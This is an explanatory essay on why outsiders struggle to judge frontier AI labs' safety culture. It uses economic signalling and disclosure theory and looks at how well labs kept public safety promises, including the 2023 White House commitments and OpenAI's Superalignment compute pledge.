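# Why outsiders cannot easily observe or verify the safety culture of AI labs

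## What safety culture is and what an outsider would need to see

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and assumptions that determine what people in an organisation do when safety conflicts with speed or profit. The term comes from the nuclear industry. People now also apply it to frontier AI developers ("labs"), the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

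People are interested in AI labs' safety culture because of catastrophic risk, the chance that an AI system causes mass casualties, very large damage or a loss of human control. This risk depends partly on technical safeguards and partly on whether the people in charge of them still use them when doing so is expensive. Most of the people who want to know this are outsiders, who must judge a developer without free access to its staff, records or unreleased models. Economists call this information asymmetry, in which one side knows something relevant that the other cannot check. Holz argued in *Who checks what AI can do?*, an editorial in *Science*, that even a lab's technical findings are hard to verify from outside. A lab's habits and assumptions are even harder to verify.

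### The term and its origin

An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986, in its report on the review meeting that followed the Chernobyl accident. The term spread before people agreed on its meaning, and nobody had explained how to assess a safety culture. The group tried to address both problems in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which made the term standard and defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues, "as an overriding priority", get the attention their significance warrants. The IAEA's 2016 definition, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, is almost the same but no longer mentions nuclear plants.

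"Overriding" is the most demanding part of the definition. The group wanted operators to state plainly that safety comes before production and project schedules when they conflict, so a company that is careful only when there is no conflict does not qualify. Under the rest of the definition, issues should get the attention they warrant, so managers can still hear a concern out, judge it minor and carry on.

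The group also expected safety culture to be hard to assess. Dedication and a questioning attitude are intangible, so it proposed to judge them by their tangible signs. It expected everyone in the industry to read its description of a good culture and reply, "But this is what we do already", so it added an appendix of about 140 questions. The questions include whether staff follow procedures strictly even when quicker methods are available, whether anyone can name a case in which attitude to safety decided a promotion, and whether managers use a safety-related delay in starting up a plant to show that safety comes first.

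An AI version of the appendix would need few changes, but whoever uses it must be able to enter the lab and ask the questions. The IAEA meant them mainly for self-examination, and it assumed that regulators would have some presence at the plant and some access to its documents and operating staff. Few people who want to judge an AI lab have anything similar. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside assessments of AI as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users and that assessments of safety culture were "comparatively rare".

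### Three levels of culture

*Organizational Culture and Leadership*, by the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein (2010), gives the usual account of why culture is hard to read from outside. It divides culture into three levels by how visible they are. Artefacts are what a newcomer can see and hear, such as offices, manners, behaviour, charters, organisation charts and published lists of values. Stated values are the ideals and reasons that members offer. Underlying assumptions are beliefs so taken for granted that acting against them seems inconceivable to members, and a colleague who questions them seems foreign or crazy. Schein considers these assumptions the essence of a culture, and argues that anyone who does not know them cannot tell how to interpret the artefacts or how much to believe the stated values.

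Schein's example of an artefact is the pyramid. The Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids, and an observer could describe them in detail without learning that the Egyptian ones were tombs while the Maya ones served as both tombs and temples. Similarly, a safety committee on an organisation chart may hold a veto that everyone respects, or it may only approve what others have already decided. Organisation theorists call such a gap between formal structure and practice decoupling. Stated values may be only aspirations or rationalisations. Hewlett-Packard emphasised consensus and teamwork in "The HP Way", but engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

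Outsiders mostly see the two upper levels, and attempts to measure culture from public documents cover only those levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 10% for "strong risk culture". The score was based on a sentence in the company's safety policy about updating its measures over time, which was the only relevant thing the graders found there. The mark is fair for the document, but the company's staff might be far more careful than the sentence suggests, or less careful.

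Schein also described how assumptions form. Someone proposes a course of action, the group tries it, it works, and after enough repetitions nobody remembers that it was ever open to debate. Experience alone may therefore not teach caution. If a lab overrules its testers five times and no visible harm follows, its staff may, on Schein's account, come to assume that testers exaggerate.

To uncover a group's assumptions, Schein recommended living in the group for a long time or talking to insiders. In a passage quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, he also recommended looking for conflicts between what an organisation professes and what its members do. An outsider can easily find out what an AI lab professes, but what its members do mostly happens inside the lab, out of public view.

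### A release meeting

An invented example shows how much stays inside a lab. A lab plans to release a new model on Tuesday. On the Thursday before, a tester tells the release meeting that one set of results looks odd. The model may be giving more help with a dangerous task than the summary suggests, and she would like two more weeks to find out. The head of product replies that a competitor is about to launch and that a large customer has been promised the date. Someone senior has to decide whether to delay the release.

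| What the meeting settles | Who knows | What reaches outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the tester gets her two weeks | Those present, and soon most of the team | A release date, usually without the date first planned, so that a delay is invisible |
| Whether she must show danger or the product team must show safety | Those present, if they notice | At most a line in a published policy about who decides |
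| What becomes of the odd result | The tester, her manager, whoever edits the published test report | That report, in wording the company chose |
| What becomes of the tester | She and her colleagues, over the following year | Perhaps a resignation, with or without a reason |
| What two more weeks would have found | Nobody, if the answer is no | Nothing, unless the flaw shows up in use |

Suppose the senior person at one company says yes, and the extra tests find nothing. At another company the senior person says no, and the model happens to be fine. In both cases the public gets a model, a date and a system card (the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks). The two companies' public records could be identical even though their safety cultures may differ completely.

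Even if the decision leaked, an outsider could not judge the lab's safety culture from it alone. The tester could be wrong, and a careful manager might refuse the delay after an hour of good questions because another safeguard already covers the danger. A careless manager might grant the two weeks because the launch event had already been postponed. An outsider would need to know the reasons for the decision and, ideally, see a series of such meetings, including some in which a delay would be expensive.

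The example resembles situations described in nuclear power, AI development and spaceflight. The IAEA treated conversations between managers and staff who worry about a delayed restart as one place to see commitment to safety. Among AI developers, Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early so that a release can go ahead on time. The best-known parallel is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in 1986. *What will be AI's Challenger disaster?* (2025) recounts that a presidential commission found NASA had ignored engineers' warnings and pressed teams to proceed despite known risks. The public learned this from an investigation that began after the crew had died.

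### Hidden action and hidden type

Economists call this the principal-agent problem and have studied it for decades. An agent acts, and a principal, who knows less than the agent, lives with the results. The relationship doesn't require a contract. In *The Economics of Agency*, Arrow (1984) counted society as the principal and a polluter as its agent, and stockholders as the principals of their company's managers. By that reasoning, the public is a principal of every frontier lab.

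One of the two kinds of ignorance Arrow distinguished is the hidden-action problem (also called moral hazard), in which the principal cannot see what the agent does. The problem persists only if chance also affects the outcome, because otherwise the principal could infer the action from the result. Catastrophic risk easily meets that condition. Suppose, for illustration, that cutting corners raises a lab's annual chance of a serious accident from 1% to 3%. A lab that cuts corners would still have a 97% chance of a year without a serious accident, compared with 99% for a careful lab. Someone who watches only for accidents would need a long time to tell the two labs apart.

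In a hidden-information problem, the agent knows something that the principal does not. The principal may then see the action and still be unable to tell whether it was the right one, like the outsider above who saw the leaked decision. The agent's private knowledge may also be about the agent itself. For example, a buyer of life insurance often knows better than the insurer how likely he is to die young. Game theorists call this a hidden type. *Moral Hazard* (1999) gives the textbook scheme, in which one player has a type before any agreement and the other player cannot observe it.

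For a lab, the hidden action is what managers did with the tester's request when nobody outside was looking. The hidden type is whether the company's people would put safety first even if that meant a great sacrifice and no one would ever find out. Actions don't always reveal type, since a careful company may cut corners in one bad week and a careless one may run every test on its list while an assessor is in the building. Inspection helps reveal hidden actions, at least those inspected. Safety culture is closer to type because it is a disposition that carries over from one decision to the next, and outsiders care most about decisions that no lab has yet had to make.

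The difficulty of telling careful labs from less careful ones also affects competition between them. Brundage and colleagues warn of adverse selection, in which responsible developers spend more on safety while less cautious ones spend less and make similar claims. If customers cannot tell the difference, the responsible developers get no credit for the extra spending.

### Goods whose quality the buyer never learns

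Buyers can usually judge quality either by inspecting a product before paying, as with clothes, or by using it, as with wine. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after use. Car repair is the standard example. The car runs again, but the owner cannot tell whether it needed the new part, or even whether the mechanic fitted one. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with the folk remedy of asking the mechanic to leave the old part in the boot.

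Some economists use the term for goods that differ in how they were made, such as organic food or tuna from dolphin-friendly boats. The shopper knows what she wants but cannot taste whether she got it. These goods are the closest match to safety culture. A customer who uses the new model every day has no old part to ask for, and she will find the model just as quick and helpful whether or not the tester got her fortnight.

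The evidence on reputation as a remedy in such markets is discouraging. In an experiment reported in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011), 936 people traded as buyers and sellers under sixteen sets of rules. Liability, a rule that sellers must provide a quality good enough for the buyer's problem, helped most. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before made little difference to how well the market worked. Competition lowered prices, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient, because sellers often supplied too little.

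Applying the result to AI labs requires some care. Buyers in the experiment learned afterwards whether their problem was solved, whereas a lab's customers may never learn how close a release came to disaster. The experimenters could also impose liability by rule, while a court needs visible harm that it can trace to someone. If anything, these differences make reputation look weaker as a check on safety culture.

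### Who the outsiders are

Regulators and legislators decide what rules to write, when to investigate, and how far to rely on a company's own safety process. Businesses and government agencies decide whether to build on a lab's models, knowing that a court may later find that choice negligent. Investors decide whether to fund the company and at what price. Insurers decide whether to cover it, and Brundage and colleagues report that some have excluded AI-related harm altogether. Researchers decide which published results to trust and what to test for themselves. Members of the public, who bear the risk even if they never use the products or take a position on policy, decide whether to use the products and which policies to support.

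Outsiders do not all need the same evidence. A firm that wants a model to sort invoices can test it on old invoices and largely ignore the lab's safety culture. An insurer can misjudge individual companies as long as its premiums are right on average. A regulator worried about catastrophe has the hardest task, because she must predict how a few people will behave in a rare, high-stakes situation and cannot wait to see whether she was right.

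Outsiders have to judge a company's safety culture from public promises, formal structures, ratings, staff testimony, incident reports, product failures, the findings of assessors whom companies let in, binding rules that a company imposes on itself, and acts that require it to give something up. Some of this evidence is cheap talk, meaning statements that a company loses nothing by making or going back on and that nobody can check. A smaller part consists of costly signals, meaning acts that are feasible for a careful company but that a careless one would not find worth copying.

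## When a signal is believable

A careful company and a careless one can both say they put safety first. Economists have studied three ways someone who knows more can convince someone who knows less: by talking, by giving something up, and by revealing facts that others can check. Each works only under certain conditions, and AI labs often do not meet them.

### Cheap talk

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender with private information and a receiver who must act on the sender's message. The sender gives up nothing to send the message, and the receiver cannot check it. The receiver's action affects both of them, but they want slightly different actions, and the receiver knows this.

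Suppose a lab knows how careful it is on a scale from 0 to 100. A regulator wants to give the lab an amount of freedom that matches its score, while the lab wants ten points more. If the regulator believed any number the lab announced, a lab at 50 would announce 60. A regulator who expected this would subtract ten, so the lab would announce 70, and so on. The regulator therefore cannot rely on the lab to report its exact score honestly.

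Vaguer messages can be believable. Suppose labs below 30 say "low" and labs above 30 say "high". The regulator grants the midpoint of the reported range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". A lab at 30 would like 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no preference between the two words. Labs below 30 prefer 15 and those above 30 prefer 65, so no lab has a reason to lie.

No scheme with more than two messages works when there is a ten-point gap between what the lab and the regulator want. If the gap shrinks to two points, five messages can work, with dividing lines at 4, 16, 36 and 64. If it grows to 25 points, even "low" and "high" fail, and the regulator may as well ignore the lab. Game theorists call such uninformative messages "babbling", and *The Confidence Game* (2026) describes babbling as where communication ends up as the two sides' objectives diverge.

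Crawford and Sobel proved that the pattern is general. In every equilibrium of their model, the sender in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and corrected them.

In the example, the most flattering message is the vaguest. "High" covers 70 points and "low" only 30. With five messages, the top one covers 36 points and the bottom one only four. Every lab wants to seem a little more careful than it is, so outsiders learn less when a lab praises itself than when it admits a weakness.

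How far a lab's interests overlap with those of outsiders also depends on the subject. A lab's managers would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, so they have some reason to be truthful about a danger that outsiders could help reduce, but much less reason to be truthful about whether the lab needs closer supervision. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that a company's explicit promise to behave ethically is not enough to show that it means to. Such promises would be informative only if the companies that made them also reliably behaved ethically.

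Some statements carry a penalty for the speaker if they are false, and Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) belongs to a line of work that studies them. A lab that risks a lawsuit or a regulator's fine for a false statement has more reason to tell the truth, provided that someone could show the statement to be false. A court could establish that "We tested the model for six weeks" is false, but it could hardly do the same for "Safety is our first priority."

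### Costly signals

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed how an action can be convincing even if nobody trusts the person who takes it. In its model, some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and the employer wants to identify the more productive ones before hiring. Education does not make anyone more productive, but a given amount *y* costs the more productive applicants *y*/2 and the others *y*.

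Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement then raises an applicant's pay by 1. A less productive applicant spends *y\** to meet it, so he doesn't study if *y\** is greater than 1. A productive applicant spends only half of *y\**, so she studies if *y\** is less than 2. For any requirement between 1 and 2, only the productive applicants study, which makes the employer's belief about educated people true.

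The same reasoning applies to a lab that delays a release for more testing. Suppose a lab would gain 100, through contracts, easier recruitment and lighter supervision, if it convinced outsiders that it was careful. A careful lab would lose 60 by delaying, and a careless one would lose 140.

| Cost of the delay | Careful lab | Careless lab | What outsiders learn from a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 if careful, 140 if careless | Gains 40, so it delays | Would lose 40, so it does not | The lab is careful |
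| 60 if careful, 80 if careless | Gains 40, so it delays | Gains 20, so it delays too | Nothing |

The careful lab makes the same sacrifice for the same reason in both rows, but in the second row it can no longer prove anything by doing so, because the sacrifice has become easier for someone else to make.

The second row is unstable because outsiders would not keep giving a reward of 100 for something every lab does. Suppose half of all labs are careful, and the reward is proportional to outsiders' confidence that a lab is careful. Every careful lab could then delay, along with one careless lab in four. Four out of five labs that delay would be careful, which makes the reward 80, and at that reward a careless lab does equally well whether or not it delays. A careful lab is four times as likely to delay as a careless one. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. A delay is then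 evidence of carefulness but well short of proof, and most evidence about labs is probably no stronger.

A delay can hurt a careless lab more than a careful one. A careful lab would have wanted some of the extra testing anyway, so it benefits from part of the delay. A careless lab sees little value in the tests, and may have chosen its investors and staff for a race to be first. But the difference could easily shrink or reverse, because a careless lab loses little by waiting if it is far behind its competitors or its product is not ready.

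Spence also described ways signalling fails. Suppose half the applicants are productive, and the employer assumes that anyone without a certain education is not. He pays 1 to people without it and 1.5, the applicants' average productivity, to people with it. If the education costs less than 0.5, everyone gets it, and the employer learns nothing from it. No applicant gains by skipping it, because the employer would assume they were unproductive. Publishing a safety policy may work the same way. It costs a company little, and a company without one would stand out, so outsiders learn little from the existence of a policy, though they may learn something from its content.

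Sometimes no signal of the right size exists. In one variation of Spence's model, applicants can buy only one unit of education or three. One unit is too little to distinguish the productive applicants, and three cost more than any applicant would gain from them. A lab may face the same problem if a week's delay would barely hurt any company and a year's delay would ruin even a careful one.

In Spence's model, an employer finds out how productive people are some time after hiring them, and corrects his beliefs about education if they were wrong. Outsiders rarely find out how careful a lab was, so if they wrongly believe that careless labs never delay releases, they might go on believing it for years.

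### Disclosure and unravelling

A company can also publish facts that others can check. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) explained why it might do so even when the facts are unflattering. In his example, a seller has a closed box of apples. Buyers can tell from its size that it holds at most 100, and they know that the seller knows how many are inside. The seller can say as little as he likes but is not allowed to lie.

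If the seller says nothing about how many apples are in the box, buyers can conclude that it is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and got a better price. If he says "at least six", they can conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". He therefore gains nothing by being vague. Grossman chose a hard case, in which the seller has no competitors and will never meet the buyer again, and still found that the seller reveals everything.

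Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of the data about his product but cannot misreport it. The buyer responds with what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

Economists call this unravelling. Suppose an assessor has given three labs safety scores of 90, 60 and 30. Each lab knows its own score and can publish it with the assessor's certificate. Outsiders know the three scores but not which lab has which, and they value a silent lab at the average of the unpublished scores.

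If all three labs stay silent, outsiders value each at the average, 60, so the lab with 90 does better by publishing. Outsiders then value the two silent labs at their average, 45, so the lab with 60 publishes too. Outsiders then know that the last lab has 30, and it gains nothing by staying silent.

If AI labs behaved like this, outsiders could learn a great deal without a law forcing companies to publish. Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter, in *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology*, list the assumptions behind the result. Buyers must know that the seller has the information, both sides must interpret it the same way, and the seller must be able to communicate it credibly and at no cost. Milgrom acknowledged that his version was extreme, since the buyer in it can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know".

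A lab's claim to have a strong safety culture is hard to verify. Grossman contrasted a doctor who discloses his class standing and the number of malpractice suits against him with one who says he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. Patients can check the first doctor's claims but not the second's, partly because nobody has defined "best". "Strong safety culture" has the same problem. A lab could publish facts that bear on its culture, such as how often managers overruled testers, but someone would have to check them against internal records.

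Grossman proposed warranties for qualities that are too hard to verify. Few buyers can judge how well a car was built, but anyone can see that it has broken down, and a guarantee against breakdowns costs the maker of bad cars more than the maker of good ones. A lab could promise to pay for any harm its models cause, but it could not fully keep that promise after a catastrophe if the damage exceeded everything it owned.

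Labs' written commitments do not look like the result of unravelling. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored companies' safety policies on how far they commit to sharing test results. Scores ranged from 0% to 77%, with Anthropic the highest. Google DeepMind received 43%, for "aiming" to inform government authorities in certain serious cases without committing to publish its results. The scores measure only promises, and a company may publish more than it has promised. Still, if silence hurt companies as much as Grossman's argument implies, they would probably compete to promise more.

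### Silence with an innocent explanation

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would not help a competitor. People commonly believed that managers had earnings forecasts whose release would move the share price without changing the earnings, yet managers were reluctant to release them. As Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter summarise his answer, investors cannot be sure that the manager has any information. Managers with good news disclose it. Those with bad news stay silent, and investors cannot distinguish them from managers who have no news, because a manager cannot prove that he has none.

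To see how much protection this gives, suppose now that each of the three labs has only an even chance of having a score, perhaps because the assessor had time for only some of them, and that outsiders cannot tell which labs have one. The labs that would score 90 and 60 publish if they can. A silent lab could therefore be any of the three labs if it has no score, or the worst lab withholding its score of 30. These four cases are equally likely, so outsiders value a silent lab at the average of 90, 60, 30 and 30, which is 52.5.

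The worst lab now gains 22.5 points by saying nothing, so unravelling stops before it reaches that lab. Outsiders underrate good labs that have no score, because they partly suspect them of hiding something. The more common missing scores are, the closer outsiders' rating of a silent lab comes to 60, the average of all three labs.

An AI lab's silence has several possible explanations. The simplest is that nobody ran the test, and the lab may even have avoided running it. In an extension of their model, Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter let managers decide whether to pay for information about their own company's risk. Managers then disclose the risk only if the information is cheap enough and the risk turns out to be low enough. A lab that expects an embarrassing result could save money and trouble by not running the test, and outsiders couldn't distinguish it from a lab that never thought of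 the test.

Developers may also stay silent for security reasons. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that detailed descriptions of safeguards, and of how a developer tests them, could help attackers. It also warns that developers may be reluctant to publish such tests when the results point to weak safeguards. In either case, a developer can publicly cite security as its reason for not publishing.

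*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If the lab warns the public, defenders can protect themselves, but a rival may infer that the lab has made progress and speed up its own research. In the model, an advanced lab warns less often because it has a more valuable lead to lose.

Here is an example of the effect with invented numbers. Suppose a warning is worth 50 to the lab but has an even chance of making the rival speed up, in which case a less advanced lab would lose 20 and an advanced one 60. The average loss is then 10 for the less advanced lab and 30 for the advanced one, so the less advanced lab will spend up to 40 on preparing the warning and the advanced lab up to 20. If the cost of preparing it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 120, the less advanced lab warns one time in three and the advanced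 lab one time in six.

An advanced lab that hides a known danger may be putting its commercial lead before safety, but it may also be staying silent to reduce the risk of an accident. In Ding's model, part of the loss from disclosure is the extra accident risk when a rival rushes. An outsider who sees only the silence cannot tell which reason the lab had, or whether it had found a danger at all.

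Outsiders can draw conclusions from a company's silence about a result if they know that the result exists. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an agreement under which a developer could block publication of an outside assessor's findings but would still have to disclose the purpose and dates of the assessment. If it blocked publication, the public would know that it had findings and chose to hide them. Outsiders can't draw that conclusion after a silent exit, in which a company leaves an assessment without the public learning that it took part.

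Disclosure can also fail because readers have limited time. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data. The salesman shows his most favourable results, and a rational buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. The reader of a system card that reports ten tests could apply the same rule if she knows that the lab ran forty. If she does not know how many it ran, she cannot tell whether it withheld any results, as in Dye's model.

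### Four ways to make a signal costly

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the theory of costly signals to AI. It distinguishes four mechanisms, which differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether the sender's later conduct affects it. The table applies them to a company, with examples based on CSET's.

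| Mechanism | When the company pays | AI illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever it does later | Building a large facility for testing models |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing checks on how it uses the chips in its data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some of the money through its later conduct | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

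The scheme comes from research on international crises. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) takes tying hands and sunk costs from a 1997 study by the political scientist James Fearon, and the other two from later work by Quek. Fearon's standard example, a country that mobilises its troops, combines two mechanisms. The country spends money at once, and it also changes its later incentives because it is now better placed to fight. Quek's example of a reducible cost is a bomb shelter, which is expensive to build but reduces a country's losses if it goes to war.

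CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will be penalized if it backs down. Strictly speaking, that describes tying hands and leaves out sunk costs, such as the money a company spends on building a testing facility, which is gone whether or not the company ever takes the test results seriously.

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that an aggressive state would gain more than a restrained one by reassuring its rivals, because it could wait until it was strong enough and then attack. It would therefore willingly incur sunk or installment costs, and doing so would not change what it wanted to do later.

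The argument about states partly applies to labs. The delay example assumed that both labs valued outsiders' trust at 100, but the careless lab could easily value it more, because it has more to lose from close supervision. If it valued trust at 160, it would accept a delay that cost 140 and come out 20 ahead. A large difference in costs is therefore not enough to make a signal believable if the careless lab also has more to gain.

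Tying hands avoids this problem in principle, because a company is penalized only if it breaks its word. Safety frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy can work this way, but only if someone notices when the company breaks a promise and imposes a penalty that outweighs what it gained. Patell and Guest doubt that reputational damage would be enough when the gains are very large. A penalty that would frighten a company today might also seem trivial to it after a big technical advance.

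A state's intentions can also change with its personnel, whereas standard signaling models assume that the sender's type stays fixed. Labs have the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree, because they can expand or change leaders within a year or two. Even a perfectly accurate signal of a lab's culture could be out of date by the next major release.

### Would a careless company do this too?

An outsider who sees a company do something that seems responsible can ask whether a careless company would have done it too. If so, the act, however admirable or expensive, is not evidence that the company is careful.

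An expensive action doesn't show that a lab is careful if it would cost a careless lab the same amount. Suppose a lab donates to university safety research, and outsiders respond with trust worth 100 to the lab. If the donation is 50, careful and careless labs both gain by giving. If it is 150, neither would give for the sake of trust alone. A careful lab might still give because it values the research, but a careless one might give for the publicity or the contact with future employees. The size of a donation therefore doesn't show outsiders whether a lab is careful, though the donation may do a great deal of good.

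The sacrifice must therefore differ between careful and careless companies, and outsiders must be able to see that the company made it. The two-week delay the tester wanted would be useless as a signal, even if it made the company lose a large customer, because outsiders never knew the original date.

If the company announces the delay, outsiders face the problem of what Rosenstock calls fakeability, or how hard it is to send a signal successfully without doing what it stands for. A company whose product needs two more weeks of ordinary repairs can say it is using the time for safety tests, without delaying the release any further. To rule this out, an outsider would need to see the release plan from before the tester spoke and some record of what the staff did during the two weeks.

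Rosenstock notes that companies can send easy signals without changing their behaviour much, while more demanding ones may be incompatible with staying competitive. Once companies know that an action counts as a signal, they also have a reason to perform it for show, which can weaken its connection with the behaviour behind it. That is one reason to look at things a company never meant as signals. Rosenstock argues that every visible act or omission can carry information, and that companies cannot choose which ones others will use to judge them.

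Even people who know the industry well can disagree about a signal. In April 2026, as Ding recounts, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted general access to the model and started a project to help defenders fix the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Withholding a product normally costs a company sales, so a careless company would want to avoid it. But by making the announcement, Anthropic also told customers and investors that it had a very capable model, and a careless company might give up some sales for that publicity. Outsiders could observe neither the lost sales nor the value of the publicity, so they could not tell whether a careless company would have done the same.

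Miles Brundage, first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, wrote an earlier essay, *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, before the US election of November 2024. In it, he argued that companies and governments lacked good ways to show that their AI work was not a significant danger to others. By his standard, outsiders should be highly confident that a developer will not accidentally cause a catastrophe or let others steal the means to cause one, and that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate. They should also be confident that it does not plan to cause harm, and that they would see any change in its plans early enough to respond.

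Brundage thought that no pre-release testing of a model had come near that standard. AI has too many uses for a single inspection to cover, and the information that would reassure outsiders may also expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. He noted that outsiders can have trouble verifying a manufacturer's claims even about a simpler product such as a car, as the Volkswagen emissions scandal showed. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators still had only an ordinary user's access in late 2025, which suggests that progress since the essay has been slow.

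He saw some hope of solving the problem. Rival states have inspected each other's nuclear weapons facilities, and inspectors routinely visit chemical factories without revealing trade secrets. One of his proposals was an international system of rewards for people who report false claims about AI safety, modelled on the bounties that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays to whistleblowers. Such a system could create the difference in costs that Spence's model requires, because a lying company would risk being reported by any employee who knew, and an honest company would face little such risk.

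## Public safety promises and whether they were kept

Outsiders can test a promise about conduct more easily than a claim about values, because they can later check whether the company did what it said. Leading AI developers have made many safety promises since 2023, some alone and some jointly with governments. Several are now old enough to check, although loose wording has made this harder.

### The 2023 White House commitments

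In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models (attack them to find flaws), share information about risks, reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy). They also promised to help people identify AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

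The July commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so they did not apply to new models that merely matched existing ones. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best one.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive check of those commitments. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments. They agreed in about three-quarters of the 480 cases and settled the rest with their co-authors. The average score was 53.3%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%. Results on individual indicators varied much more.

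| Indicator | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports its models' capabilities | 16 |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Red-teams for every kind of risk the commitments list | 2 (OpenAI, Anthropic) |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 (OpenAI, Anthropic) |
| Empowers its trust and safety teams | 2 (Google, Inflection) |
| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 (Anthropic) |
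| Helps citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The scores measure public evidence of compliance, not compliance itself. The researchers used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, no company had promised to publish such evidence. A zero can therefore mean that a company broke its promise, kept it without publishing evidence, or published evidence that the researchers missed.

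Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven companies scored zero, and none got more than two of the three available points. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17%. Its results section gives 22.9%, which cannot be right, because the average would be below 21% even if the other five companies had all got two points. Wang and colleagues accept that security is a good reason for silence here, but they note that at least one company met each indicator in this group, so the others could probably say more.

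Earning a point doesn't prove compliance either. The companies did best on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92.2%, but many got those points only because they made no audio or image models. Without the four indicators in that group, the overall average would fall to roughly 47%. The researchers also gave credit for a good step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

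The indicator closest to safety culture covers trust and safety teams. To get the point, a company had to name such a team and describe its resources or its authority to deal with risks. OpenAI missed this point although it ranked first overall, while Inflection got it but scored only 36.7% overall. In the invented example of the release meeting, the company would get the point if it had written down that its testers have a say, but outsiders still wouldn't know whether the tester got her two weeks.

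The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other companies. They may be more careful, but they may also have more people to write documentation, and the forum publishes technical reports meant partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments. The study also doesn't show how much the promises changed what companies did. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but a careless company would do that too, because it helps sell the product.

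### OpenAI's 20% of compute

Also in July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power of specialised chips, which research and product teams both need. The promise specified a share of a scarce resource and a deadline, so it looked like credible evidence that OpenAI was committed to the work.

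Ten months later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that OpenAI had never kept this promise, citing about six people familiar with the team's work. The team drew on the ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. By the time of the report, both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 people. Tech Brew later relayed a *New Yorker* report that the team got around 1–2% of the company's computing power, on the oldest hardware.

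Kahn's anonymous sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it grew worse after the failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, while one said the team had lacked compute from the start. But all of them said the team never got close to 20%, and Jan Leike, who had co-led it, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Together, these accounts are fairly strong evidence that the team got far less than people expected.

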